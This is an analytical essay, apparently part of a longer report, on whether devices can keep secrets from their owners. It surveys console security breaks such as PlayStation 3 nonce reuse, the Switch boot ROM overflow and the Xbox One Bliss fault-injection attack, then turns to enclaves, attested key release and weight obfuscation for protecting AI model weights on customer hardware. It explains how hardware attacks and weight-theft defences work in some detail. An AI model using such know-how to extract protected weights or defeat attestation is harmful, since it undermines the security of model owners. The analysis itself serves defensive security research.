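Sony released the PlayStation 3 in November 2006 and at first allowed owners to install Linux on it. In January 2010 the American hacker George Hotz used a glitch and software running under Linux to take control of the console's hypervisor. Sony removed the Linux option that spring. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow revealed a far more damaging flaw in how Sony signed its software, in a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Berlin.

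Sony used a standard signing method that is secure if the signer follows its rules, one of which is to choose a new random number for each signature. Each signature gives one equation with two unknowns, the private key and the random number, which is not enough to find either. Sony used the same number repeatedly, so two signatures gave two equations with the same two unknowns, and anyone could solve them for the private key. In January 2011 Hotz published a root key for the console, and Sony sued him.

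This case is unusual among the console cases because the private keys were never in the PlayStation. Sony kept them at the company, as good practice requires, but exposed them through the signatures it distributed. Hackers could then use the keys to sign their own programs, which existing consoles accepted as Sony's. In *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked*, a blog post about the later console, The CyberSec Guru (2026) blames the mistake for rampant piracy and cheating in online games.

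The four years between the PlayStation 3's release and its break overstate how well it resisted attack. In the same talk, fail0verflow argued that many skilled hackers mainly want to run their own software, and that they had little reason to attack the console while Sony let them run Linux on it. Piracy alone attracted fewer of them. As with the arcade chips, a long period without a break may mean that few people were trying.

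The flaw that broke the security of Nintendo's Switch, released in March 2017, was in code that Nintendo had not written. The console uses a Tegra processor made by Nvidia, whose boot ROM includes a recovery mode that accepts data over a USB cable. In April 2018 the security researcher Katherine Temkin disclosed that the recovery code did not properly limit how much data it copied. Someone with the console could send too much data, overwrite part of the processor's working memory and run their own program before the console had checked any signature. The group fail0verflow, which had found the same flaw independently, published its version of the attack at almost the same time.

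The flaw gave an attacker control at the earliest stage of start-up, when secrets in the processor's fuses were still accessible, without the need to open the console or damage a chip. It also affected other products with the same processor. Because the flaw was in the boot ROM, Nintendo could not fix it with an update and had to fix it in new units. According to The CyberSec Guru, older Switches then sold at a premium because their owners could always hack them.

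### The PlayStation 5 keys

The PlayStation 5 came out in November 2020 and resisted hacking better than its predecessor. Hackers found several ways into its software, but Sony could close those with updates. According to Notebookcheck, someone posted the console's boot ROM keys online on 31 December 2025, and they spread quickly through forums and wikis.

It is still unclear where the keys came from. Much of the press coverage relied on The CyberSec Guru, a blog that reported the material had appeared on a public wiki for PlayStation developers and in private chat groups. It named one member of the hacking scene who had posted details and another who had confirmed them. TechSpot repeated both names and called the leak "alleged". The blog did not explain how anyone had obtained the keys, so the cause could have been a flaw in the boot ROM, an attack on the chip or a leak from a company. It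 argued that the keys were real, citing as part of its evidence that the social network X had deleted a post about them. This is weak evidence, since a platform can delete a post on request without knowing whether its contents are genuine.

If the keys are genuine, Sony can't withdraw them from consoles it has already sold. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* explains that they are burned into the main processor, so the only way to invalidate them is to put different chips in new units. Sony could encrypt its next bootloader with a new key, but existing processors couldn't decrypt it.

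The keys let people try to decrypt the official bootloader and study it for mistakes. The CyberSec Guru claimed that an attacker could also sign their own bootloader and the console would accept it, but this confuses the decryption key with the private signing key. A console must contain the key that decrypts its bootloader but doesn't need the one that signs it, so nobody can get the signing key from a console unless Sony has repeated something like its PlayStation 3 mistake.

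A developer whose comments circulated with the news similarly said that an attacker would need further secrets from the processor's fuses or a bug in the boot ROM, and that either would take an immense amount of work. In its answers to readers, the same blog post acknowledged that the keys did not provide an instant jailbreak (a way to run unapproved software) and that a hacker would still need another flaw. The one it described was an ordinary software bug in a PlayStation 2 game that runs on the newer console.

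As of early January 2026, the leak had not produced a jailbreak by itself. The CyberSec Guru, who had overstated what the keys could do, predicted custom firmware that would survive a restart, better emulators, and a revised console with new keys late in the year. Sony lost the secrecy of the bootloader on every console with those keys once people could read it, whether or not those predictions came true or anyone ever managed to alter the bootloader.

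### Errors or possession?

Nobody in these cases broke a sound cipher by analyzing the ciphertext. The closest was the second Xbox check, where Microsoft used a cipher for a job it was unsuited to. In the other cases, a key crossed a circuit board unencrypted, a company reused a random number, boot code copied too much data, or a processor produced a wrong result when someone disturbed it. Stronger encryption would not have prevented any of these failures.

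Supporters of the view that whoever possesses the device wins can cite these cases alongside the arcade record. Harrison and colleagues object that researchers often cite modchips to justify new devices for detecting tampering on circuit boards, without examining how any particular modchip worked. In the Xbox and Xbox 360, they found mostly errors in design and implementation. A chip sent out keys unencrypted, or the console failed to check code before running it, and engineers already knew how to avoid both. On this account, attackers worked on the board, but their access to it was not why they succeeded.

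The final Xbox 360 is good evidence that possessing a console is not enough to break its security. Many of the same people attacked it as had attacked earlier versions, but the published attacks stopped working after Microsoft corrected the known errors. The Xbox One is further evidence, since the researchers knew of no modchips for it in 2024.

However, part of their case depends on what they count as an error. They include glitching, on the grounds that careful designers can add repeated checks and random delays. This is useful advice, but counting glitching as an error makes the claim hard to test, because any successful attack then counts as the designers' mistake. They are more cautious about side channels, such as variations in power use that reveal a key over many thousands of operations, and admit that these are difficult to eliminate completely.

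Knowing that each mistake was avoidable does not help a manufacturer much, because it has to avoid all of them before the first unit ships, including those in a supplier's boot ROM, while attackers can buy a unit and spend years on it. The objection also applies better to control over what a device runs than to the secrecy of what it stores. When Microsoft closed a hole in a later version of the Xbox 360, it stopped people from running their own software on that version, but it could not take back any shared secret they had already copied from an earlier one.

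## The case that a device can hold out long enough: the Xbox One

Microsoft came closest to avoiding all those mistakes with the Xbox One. In the Microsoft slides *Hardening With Hardware*, Weston (2018) repeats an old rule that a computer stops being yours once an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it, then writes "We aspire to do more" and gives the console as an example. The Xbox One went on sale on 22 November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its hardware security for more than twelve years.

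That record supports the view that a manufacturer only has to make an attack cost more than it is worth for as long as the contents are valuable, rather than keep them secret forever.

### The owner as the attacker

Tony Chen worked on Xbox security from 2011 and, according to Microsoft (*Tony Chen*), designed the Xbox One's protections with the company's hardware team and the chip maker AMD. He explained the design publicly in October 2019, and 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an attendee's account of the talk, describes his reasoning.

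Chen started by asking who has the machine. PC security protects the owner from outsiders, but a console's owner may be the attacker, because breaking its security could let him play pirated games or cheat online. Console makers sell the hardware at a loss and earn the money back on games, so they treat piracy as a threat to the company's survival. Sega is the account's cautionary example.

Chen's team aimed to make modifying a console cost more than the price of ten games, or about $600. They accepted that some invasive attacks on silicon will get through almost any defence, and assumed that their attacker would not buy the machines chip makers use to analyse their own products.

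This target determined which components the designers trusted. They trusted only the main chip, because its 28-nanometre features were too small for an owner to alter at a reasonable price. An owner could replace the flash memory, hard drive, disc drive or working memory with a device that imitated it. The designers therefore assumed that attackers would tap and manipulate every pin on the main chip, whereas the team behind the original Xbox had assumed the opposite.

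Ten games is a sensible limit for one owner deciding whether to modify one console. It is less useful against a group that finds an attack once and sells it to thousands of owners, each of whom pays a small share of the research. Modchips have typically cost around $50. 3mdeb recounts Chen's description of an organised group that bought several Xboxes (the account doesn't name the model), stripped the chip layer by layer and worked out where to drill. To keep the price of an attack above $600 per console, the designers had to make it expensive to repeat even after someone had published it.

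### Layers around a small core

The Xbox One starts from a boot ROM in a security processor, a small separate processor inside the main chip. The code is on the same silicon as the processor that runs it, so it never crosses the circuit board. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the executable part at about 19 kilobytes, which Microsoft reviewed heavily. This code checks two kinds of signature on the next program before letting it run.

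Several other defences protect the boot ROM while it runs. Hardware-enforced memory isolation limits which areas of memory the code can read, change or run. Microsoft disabled the debug connections. The code also pauses for random intervals, which makes it hard for an attacker to time a particular step. The abstract of the talk that later described the break, reproduced in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), also lists redundant checks and circuits that monitor power and memory for irregularities. Microsoft had used some of these ideas in the last version of the Xbox 360, but the Xbox One had them from the first unit sold.

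The designers expected attackers to compromise some of the software above the boot ROM and tried to limit the damage. The system firmware, the hypervisor, the core of the operating system and the applications each have their own protection. Keys are available only during the stage of start-up that needs them. The console's global key, which protects the first bootloader and helps decrypt games, is accessible only while the boot ROM is running, so a hacker who takes over the operating system later cannot read it.

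The console also decrypts each game inside the main chip and re-encrypts it under a different key before putting it in working memory. As on the Xbox 360, fuses block a return to older software. Programs can't modify the operating system's files, so a full restart returns the console to a trusted state. The keys change between versions, so breaking one version doesn't let an attacker decrypt or run later updates and games.

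With these arrangements, Microsoft could recover from a compromise of any layer except the boot ROM, which is permanent and runs when the most important keys are available. As the designers reduced what an attacker could get from the upper layers, the console's security depended more on those 19 kilobytes of code.

### Was the PlayStation 4 uncracked too?

In the abstract of his talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) wrote that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, but that his own product, the Xbox One, and Sony's PlayStation 4 had both lasted almost six years without anyone cracking them for piracy or cheating. The public record supports this claim for the Xbox One but contradicts it for the PlayStation 4.

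Years before he spoke, hackers were running Linux on the PlayStation 4. fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2015* describes a demonstration that relied entirely on software flaws. According to Kotaku, the console had been jailbroken by 2016. By January 2018, according to International Business Times, people with a suitable console could download a pirated copy of Uncharted 4 and run it without trouble. Birch's *PlayStation 4 Pirated Games Now Available Online* lists Grand Theft Auto V and Diablo III among the other games already copied. Later that year, a hacker released an attack on system software that Sony had issued only in January, according to KitGuru's *There is now an exploit for PS4 consoles running firmware 5.05*.

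The early piracy did Sony little harm, though. It worked on a version of the system software that Sony had replaced in November 2016, so a pirate needed a console that had missed more than a year of updates. Push Square (2018) noted that nearly all games from 2017 onwards required newer software. International Business Times reckoned that most of the games pirates could get were already selling for $20 or less. Sony's updates protected new games, at least until hackers found the next flaw. Although the PlayStation 4's protection failed, the case gives some support to the idea that protection only has to outlast the value of what it guards.

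The PlayStation 4 is poor evidence about physical attacks, because its hackers hardly needed them. The group fail0verflow used hardware attacks only for research, and saw little reason to rely on them when the software had enough flaws.

It is more useful as a comparison. Both consoles came out in the same generation, and within about three years the manufacturer of only one had lost control of its console's software. This suggests that Microsoft's layers of security made a difference, but people also wanted to break one console more than the other.

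### Little reason to attack

The PlayStation 4 outsold the Xbox One by two to one, so an attack on the Xbox One had a smaller audience. Commenters on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, gave two further reasons why the console held out so long (*Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*).

One reason the Xbox One held out was that Microsoft let people run their own software on it. Anyone could register a console for development and use an official developer mode to install emulators and other homemade programs, which console makers usually forbid. Commenters in the Hacker News discussion remembered this as a deliberate deterrent, which fits fail0verflow's argument about Linux on the PlayStation 3.

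The other reason was that most Xbox One games were also on the PC, often in better versions, so pirates, cheaters and archivists could get what they wanted there with much less trouble. One Hacker News commenter concluded that the console's best protection was hackers' lack of interest in it.

The PlayStation 5 shows how much hackers' motives can matter. By October 2026 hackers had a working jailbreak for the console, and people were using it to pirate games in large numbers. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) says that the hacking effort grew sharply after Sony announced it would stop making discs for new games by 2028. Microsoft had attracted less anger because it was letting players turn discs they owned into digital licences. Barr also credits new AI tools with much of the recent surge in modding, so Sony's announcement is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

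Low incentive can't fully explain why the Xbox One survived for twelve years either. A developer mode satisfies people who want to run their own programs, but not those who want free games, and PC versions of games don't help people who own only a console. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* refers to numerous failed attempts to hack it over more than a decade, but gives no details, so it is hard to tell how serious they were.

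This uncertainty affects how useful the Xbox One is as a precedent. If the console held out for twelve years mainly because of its design, a similar chip should also protect something more valuable. But if the main reason was lack of interest in breaking it, those years are a poor guide to how long the chip would protect a secret that many capable people wanted.

### Two faults in a row

The best evidence of the design's strength comes from Markus Gaasedelen, the security researcher who broke it. At RE//verse 2026, a reverse-engineering conference, he presented Bliss, a fault-injection attack on the boot ROM. The attack that defeated most versions of the Xbox 360 also used fault injection, but Bliss needed two faults in succession.

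The first fault made the security processor skip the step that turns on memory isolation. The second occurred while the processor was copying data from the flash chip, whose contents an owner can alter, and made it run some of that data as a program. This gave Gaasedelen control of the security processor before it had derived its keys or enforced any signature checks. The console had no working debug connection, so he built his own tools and inferred what the chip was doing from signs such as its power use.

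Each fault succeeded about 1% of the time. If the two are independent, both succeed in about one try in 10,000:

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

An attacker with these odds has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 tries, and about 95% in 30,000. Unlike a locked iPhone, the Xbox One let Gaasedelen try as often as he liked.

Those are the odds after he had found settings that worked. Semiconductor Engineering reports that his search for them took millions of runs. The article, which argues for testing chips with deliberate faults, adds that few development teams could reproduce the work. A machine can do the restarting, so the number of runs was less of an obstacle than the scarcity of people able to work out what to try.

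A third independent check with the same glitch success rate would have reduced the odds to one in a million, which is still within the range of the automated runs Gaasedelen had already done. Glitching would be as hard as guessing a 128-bit key only if it required more than nineteen such faults in a row. Adding checks can make glitching slow and expensive, but it provides a far smaller security margin than encryption.

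Bliss gave Gaasedelen complete control of the console. He could decrypt every stage of the firmware, bypass the signature checks and run his own code at any level, including the hypervisor. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* says the attack also makes it possible to decrypt games. The changing keys would have limited the damage from a break in higher-level software, but they didn't stop Gaasedelen, because he controlled the code beneath them. Microsoft can't block the attack with a software update because the weakness is in the chip (Pure Xbox, 2026).

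### What twelve years bought

The Xbox One met its designers' goal. Microsoft wanted to prevent piracy from reducing its game sales, and no public attack threatened those sales while the console was its main product. When the console was broken, TechSpot called it a legacy platform and described the practical threat to Microsoft as limited. A Hacker News commenter argued that one year of protection would have justified the effort and that a whole console generation was a triumph. That judgement is fair for games, which lose much of their price within a year or two, but model weights may need protection for a different length of time.

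Bliss also gives some support to the case that whoever possesses a device will eventually break its security. One determined researcher defeated a chip that a very large company had designed specifically to resist its owner. He didn't need a software bug, and commenters who had followed the talk said the boot ROM appeared to have none. This is a difficult case for Harrison and colleagues, who blame most console breaks on avoidable errors, because the Xbox One already had the repeated checks and random delays that they recommend. They could reply that Microsoft soon added more protection to later chips, though it had already sold the first ones by then.

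As with the arcade chips, the twelve years are only the time to the first public break. Some of the information Gaasedelen used to prepare had been public since 2019, when Chen's talk described most of the security system. Gaasedelen referred to that talk extensively in his own.

How badly the protection failed depends on what the attacker wants. The boot ROM checks signatures every time the console starts, so someone who wants to play pirated games has to make both faults succeed at every start. At one success in 10,000 tries, this is far too unreliable for ordinary use. TweakTown considers the attack impractical for most people but useful for studying and preserving the firmware. Tom's Hardware suggests that someone could now build a modchip to automate the glitching, but the chip would need a much higher success rate to be worth buying. Chen's $600 threshold may therefore still hold for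 piracy on the original console.

Someone who only wants a copy of the firmware can leave the equipment running until both faults succeed once, then keep the decrypted files. A low success rate therefore protects a console maker's control over millions of machines much better than it protects a secret stored in all of them. Chen's team chose a threshold for the cost of modifying a console, which suited a company worried about piracy. A company worried about a single leak would have to make extraction cost more than the secret is worth to the best-funded attacker.

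### Later models

Bliss works only on the original 2013 version of the Xbox One. Microsoft had already been strengthening its later chips, and Weston's 2018 slides describe protection against glitching in the Xbox One X. A commenter on Hacker News inferred that Chen's team had expected this type of attack and was working on countermeasures around the time the first console came out. Another said that by announcing extra protection in the newer models, Microsoft had revealed where the older one might be weak.

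Nobody seems to have publicly broken a later Xbox One or an Xbox Series console, and no Bliss modchip appears to have reached the market by autumn 2026. Barr, surveying console hacking that October, described the PlayStation 5 jailbreak at length but treated an Xbox jailbreak as a future possibility. The newer chips may well be harder to attack, as several commenters assumed. However, Gaasedelen's work didn't extend to the current generation, so the lack of a known break is little evidence that those consoles are secure.

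Even if no one breaks them, they do little to protect a game that also runs on the 2013 console, because an attacker who wants to decrypt the game can choose the oldest console that plays it.

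## The case for sending encrypted weights to hardware the customer owns

A games console has to contain every key it needs, but an AI server in a customer's building usually has a network connection, so the model's owner can ship the weights encrypted and withhold the key until it has verified the server. Supporters of enclaves argue that this makes it reasonable to run valuable models on machines the model's owner doesn't control.

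### Data that can't leave the building

Many organisations want a leading model but can't send their data to the company that runs it. In April 2025 Google announced that its Gemini models would run in customers' own data centres, on Google Distributed Cloud. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) lists regulation, national control over data, network delays and the volume of data as reasons some customers keep everything on site. Until then, those customers had only open-source models, which they often had to set up themselves. Some customers in government, healthcare and finance had been unable to use Gemini, according to Kumar's *NVIDIA and Google Partnership Gains Momentum*. The early adopters included several Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*.

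Some of this demand looks permanent. Chirag Dekate, a Gartner analyst, told CIO Dive that some company data "will never move to the cloud". He said neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its models this way at the time. In May 2026 NVIDIA announced that SpaceXAI would also bring its models to Dell servers on customers' premises. The announcement cites a Dell survey in which 67% of AI workloads ran outside the cloud. Dell sells servers for this purpose, and its figure includes models running on personal devices.

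Phones, cars and cameras run models locally partly so that they can work offline. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) argues more broadly that inference in general should run on local hardware, with licences that tie each copy of the weights to one device.

### Two promises to two parties

*New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes the two versions of Distributed Cloud that Google sells. The air-gapped version has no outside connection and runs on hardware that Google supplies. The connected version runs on the customer's own hardware, while Google manages the software. In the connected version, Gemini runs inside confidential virtual machines on a Google-certified hardware configuration, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. A confidential virtual machine is an enclave big enough for a whole operating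 system. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a corresponding protected mode.

Google and NVIDIA promise to protect both the customer's data and the owner's model, but their announcements say more about the customer's data. Kumar names only users' prompts and the data for fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) as protected. When Google announced that the product was available, it likewise said that confidential computing protects sensitive data from tampering and leaks. The promise about the model is often vaguer. Hecht, in *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud*, says that the technology secures sensitive code in the Gemini models and that model owners can guard against unauthorised access or tampering, but doesn't mention weights. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* does mention protecting both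 model weights and prompts while they are in use.

The two promises involve different adversaries. The customer wants to protect its data from Google, a hacker or a cloud company, and has the machine safely in its own building. The model owner has to protect its weights from the customer, who can open the machine. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes between the model owner, the data owner and the service provider. A company that runs someone else's model on its own servers is both the data owner and the service provider, so the party that might want to copy the weights also controls the hardware.

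Evidence that enclaves protect customers' data therefore doesn't settle whether they protect model owners' weights. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian AI company Cohere uses confidential computing in its Model Vault to keep customers' data from Cohere and from cloud providers. Even if the product does everything Cohere promises, that won't test whether a customer with its own server could extract Cohere's weights.

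Supporters reply that the alternatives protect either the model's owner or the customer, but not both. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its design for on-site models, an online service keeps the weights from customers but requires them to send in their data, while releasing the weights openly lets customers keep their data but gives the model away. NVIDIA presents confidential computing as the only one of the three options that protects both the weights and the data.

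### How the owner releases the key

NVIDIA last updated this design, a blueprint for other companies, in June 2026. The model's owner first builds and signs the complete software image for the virtual machine, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy stating which software and hardware may have the key. The operator of the customer's servers then configures a machine and starts the image. The machine now has the encrypted weights but can't decrypt them.

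Next, a verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number used only once. The virtual machine collects signed evidence from the processor and the GPU and adds measurements of its own software, which are cryptographic fingerprints that change if anyone alters that software. All of this evidence is tied to the nonce, so the customer can't record a valid response, change the software and then replay the recording.

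The verifier compares the evidence with the owner's policy. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, revoked certificates and a GPU in an unapproved state. If everything matches, a key service confirms the requester's identity and sends the key through a secure channel to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* also requires the system to withhold the key after any mismatch and to log each release without recording prompts, weights or keys.

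On a server, this protection slows the system only slightly. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* puts performance at 98% of that of the same kind of system without it.

The scheme stops the easiest kinds of theft, such as an administrator copying the weights from disk or reading them from memory with ordinary tools. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists both among the attacks the design prevents, along with attaching a standard debugger. It treats flaws in the inference software, side channels, physical attacks and a compromised administrator of the key service as out of scope.

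Two of these exclusions matter a great deal on a customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* calls theft by the infrastructure's owner the biggest risk for model providers, and that owner is also best placed to attack the hardware physically. The blueprint also puts the key service on the customer's site. If the customer's staff run it, the model provider depends on the people it wants to keep out, so someone else has to control the service.

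Excluding software flaws leaves a gap that consoles also had. Attestation confirms that a machine runs the approved program, but not that the program is free of mistakes. A Nintendo Switch would have passed such a check despite its vulnerable boot ROM, because the ROM held exactly the code NVIDIA had put there.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard for this kind of key release called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that without something like WCM, a model's builder has a contract with the customer but no technical means of enforcing it once the weights have left the builder's data centre. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique told Pogorelec that most confidential AI protects the customer, whereas "WCM protects the model from the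 customer."

Siddique's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, from the Agentic AI Foundation, describes a design that uses a manifest, a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence a machine must present to unlock them. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign the manifest. The key service keeps its own record of which manifest to trust, so a customer can't substitute a more permissive one.

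The standard also deals with a customer who runs a genuine enclave alongside a doctored one. He could send the genuine enclave's evidence to the key service and try to pass the key he gets back to the doctored enclave. To prevent this, the genuine enclave creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its evidence. The key service seals the model's key to the workload by encrypting it with that public key, and only the enclave that produced the evidence has the private key needed to decrypt it.

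OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, and on separate AMD and Intel servers hosted in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. The hardware runs are evidence that the protocol works with real chips from the main suppliers, but they don't test whether those chips can keep a key from someone who has physical possession of them.

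The public demonstration proves less because, as Pogorelec found, it runs the key service and the workload together in one ordinary program, with made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran the example, without loading any weights, it released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The reference software passes all 91 cases in the accompanying test suite, but those cases check its logic against artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. To find out whether a particular server works, a builder has to test it separately.

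Siddique also points out that a measurement identifies the software but doesn't make it safe. If the approved program has a function for exporting weights, the attested copy has it too, so someone has to review the program for such functions before signing the manifest.

The standard has a more basic limit. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has already extracted the key from the hardware. OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved this and refers readers to published physical attacks on confidential computing chips.

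Well-designed consoles avoided this weakness. A console only checks signatures, so its manufacturer never has to ship the signing key. In attestation, the chip has to sign, so it must contain a secret signing key, and the customer has the chip. Someone who extracted that key could sign false evidence for an ordinary computer. The key service would accept the evidence and send the model's key to an unprotected machine. If the model's owner learned of the theft, it could revoke the signing key, but by then the thief might already have the weights.

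### Smaller devices: splitting or disguising the model

The server version needs an enclave large enough to hold the entire model, which phones and laptops rarely have. *Amulet* notes that newer enclaves with more protected memory are mostly for data-centre processors.

The simplest approach is to run the whole model inside the enclave, loading it in pieces. MLCapsule does this, but it can't use the GPU and wastes time moving data in and out. Other designs protect only part of the model. DarkneTZ keeps the later layers in the enclave, and Serdab keeps the early ones. TEESlice divides a model into a small private part for the enclave and a large public part for the GPU, which requires further training.

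A third group of designs sends most of the arithmetic outside the enclave but disguises it. ShadowNet transforms the weights before sending them to the GPU and keeps some of the steps between layers in the enclave. Researchers could still infer information from patterns in the disguised weights, and later designs added stronger disguises. Most designs in this group also use the enclave at every layer, which slows them down. Slalom, an influential early design, ran a small image-recognition network 14 times slower than the same network without protection.

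*Amulet*, published in December 2025, disguises the whole model and uses the enclave only at the beginning and end of each request. It assumes that the user is the attacker and controls the operating system, the GPU and all ordinary memory, but can't see inside the enclave. After attestation, the device downloads the encrypted weights. The enclave decrypts and disguises them, then puts the disguised weights in ordinary memory, where the GPU can use them.

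The disguise is a set of secret multiplications that cancel out. Take a layer with a single weight, 3, and an input of 4, so the correct output is 12. The enclave picks two secret numbers, 2 and 5. It stores the weight as 3 × 5 ÷ 2 = 7.5 and sends the GPU the input as 4 × 2 = 8. The GPU multiplies them and gets 60, which is the correct output times 5. The next layer's disguised weight includes a division by 5, and the pattern continues until the enclave removes the last secret number.

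Real layers use large tables of numbers called matrices. For an input X, weights W and random matrices P, A and B, the GPU computes

(PXA)(A<sup>−1</sup>WB) = P(XW)B

The GPU has access only to the two bracketed products on the left and their result. A and A<sup>−1</sup> cancel, which leaves the correct output XW under a new disguise. The enclave chooses a new P for each request and subtracts a random matrix from the input, so an attacker can't work out the disguise by sending carefully chosen inputs.

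Neural networks also apply simple functions to individual numbers, such as replacing negative values with zero. These functions would give wrong answers on numbers that *Amulet* had mixed together, so before applying them it replaces the mixing with a random shuffle and hides the true values among random multiples of them. The GPU can do this too, so the enclave isn't involved.

A request therefore needs only two exchanges with the enclave. In the first, the enclave disguises the user's input. In the second, it converts the disguised result into the final answer, leaving out the confidence scores that would help someone train an imitation of the model. The weights stay secret, but the device's ordinary software has to run the layers, so their sizes and order are exposed.

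On a laptop with an Intel enclave, models protected with *Amulet* took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as unprotected models on the same GPU. They ran eight to nine times faster than models run entirely in the enclave, which was too small for the larger language models. For GPT-2, an early family of OpenAI language models, the slowdown stayed at about 2.9 times from the smallest version to the largest. The disguised models gave the same classifications as the originals, but they took up more space. Among five related image-recognition networks, one grew by just over a quarter and the largest roughly tripled.

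These timings leave out the preparation of fresh random matrices for each request, which took about 0.7 seconds for the smallest GPT-2. The researchers count this time separately because they assume the device prepares the matrices while idle. They tested GPT-2 on a classification task, where one pass through the model gives the answer. A chatbot needs another pass for each token it writes, so it would probably use up the matrices much faster than the device could prepare them.

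*Amulet* includes a proof that the disguised model reveals no information about the original weights. The theorems cover each layer separately, and the paper extends them to the whole model by arguing that running the layers in sequence leaks nothing more. The result holds for any number of requests, even if the attacker chooses the inputs. The proof assumes that nobody can read the enclave's memory and that the secret matrices are uniformly random among all invertible ones, although the software draws each entry from between −1 and 1.

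"No information" is also slightly too strong if taken literally. Multiplying a matrix by invertible matrices doesn't change its rank (the number of linearly independent rows), so an attacker can compute the rank of the original weights. This makes the theorem an idealisation, though the rank reveals very little about a typical trained model.

The proof does not cover side channels, and the researchers suggest combining *Amulet* with other defences against them. *Amulet* also doesn't prevent someone from using the model's answers to build an imitation. Most importantly, the enclave handles the original weights during setup and keeps the secrets needed to use the disguised ones, so the mathematics doesn't protect the model from an attacker who can read the enclave.

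### Harder, revocable and traceable

Supporters of enclaves can argue that a model owner who ships encrypted weights with attested key release is much better off in three respects than one who relies on a contract. They don't need to show that theft is impossible.

Encrypting the weights makes them harder to steal. A customer's administrator who could once have copied a file now has to find a flaw in the approved software or attack the hardware. This would prevent many thefts, since few companies employ people who can do either. But a determined customer has some of the same advantages as the arcade hobbyists. Google certifies particular configurations for its connected service, and Shirodkar says customers can buy the NVIDIA systems through Google or other sellers. A thief could therefore practise on a spare machine before attacking the one with Gemini on it.

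Deployed models differ from consoles most in how access can be revoked. Sony can't withdraw a boot ROM key from a PlayStation 5 it has already sold. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, the enclave must renew its authorisation at set intervals or stop serving and erase its key. Google Cloud requires its connected customers to keep a constant internet connection so that attestation can continue. When researchers discover a firmware flaw, the model's owner can also refuse to send its next model to any machine that hasn't installed the fix. Sony's updates similarly protected new PlayStation 4 games from old flaws.

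Revocation is harder at a site with no outside connection. The authorisation can have an expiry date, but the enclave then needs a clock that the customer can't turn back, much as the iPhone 5c needed a count of wrong guesses that nobody could reset. Siddique mentions the need for a suitable time source, and warns that a change of state in the software doesn't prove the key has gone from memory. Revocation also can't stop a thief who already has the decrypted weights, because he can run them without the key on any sufficiently powerful computer.

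With attested release, the model's owner also has a contract with each customer and a log of every machine that received a key, whereas Microsoft did not know which of its millions of customers were trying to break an Xbox. If weights leak, investigators can start with the machines in that log. The log won't identify the source when several customers have identical copies, unless the owner has made each copy slightly different. And if the thief used a stolen attestation key, the log entry may describe a machine that never existed.

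These advantages matter most to a model owner that can tolerate an occasional leak. Such an owner can sue the customer responsible, cut off its access and soon replace the stolen model with a better one. Finding the culprit afterwards helps much less when the weights would do serious harm in the wrong hands.

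## The case for guarded sites and tamper-responding enclosures

Some security researchers think an enclave on a chip is too little protection for weights whose theft could do serious harm. Attested key release lets the model's owner check what a server is running, but whoever has the server can still open it. These researchers would either keep the hardware in a guarded building or seal it in a casing that destroys its secrets when someone breaks in.

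Guards and tamper-responding enclosures would each take away an advantage that console hackers relied on. Markus Gaasedelen had his own Xbox One, so he could work on it for as long as he wanted and make millions of attempts. An intruder in a guarded data centre has only until the guards arrive, and someone who cuts into a tamper-responding enclosure may get only one try.

### RAND's five security levels

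RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights drew on interviews with more than thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It divides attackers into five groups by resources and describes the minimum level of protection likely to stop each group. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Physical protection |
|---|---|---|
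| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who pick targets at random | A cloud provider's ordinary data centre |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guards, and entry only for authorised people |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route in, and regular searches for intruders and hidden devices |
| 4 | Most operations by the leading state hacking groups | Guards and electronic systems on every route, and no phones or laptops near the machines |
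| 5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Several armed guards at all times, nobody working alone, and frequent inspections for drill holes and replaced cables |

RAND introduced guards at level 2 and added confidential computing, which means running the model inside an enclave, at level 4. It also required the enclave to withstand physical attacks, and noted that the GPU versions then available did not. Two years later, the makers of commercial AI chips still excluded physical attacks from the threats they designed against, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit group that works with the leading AI companies.

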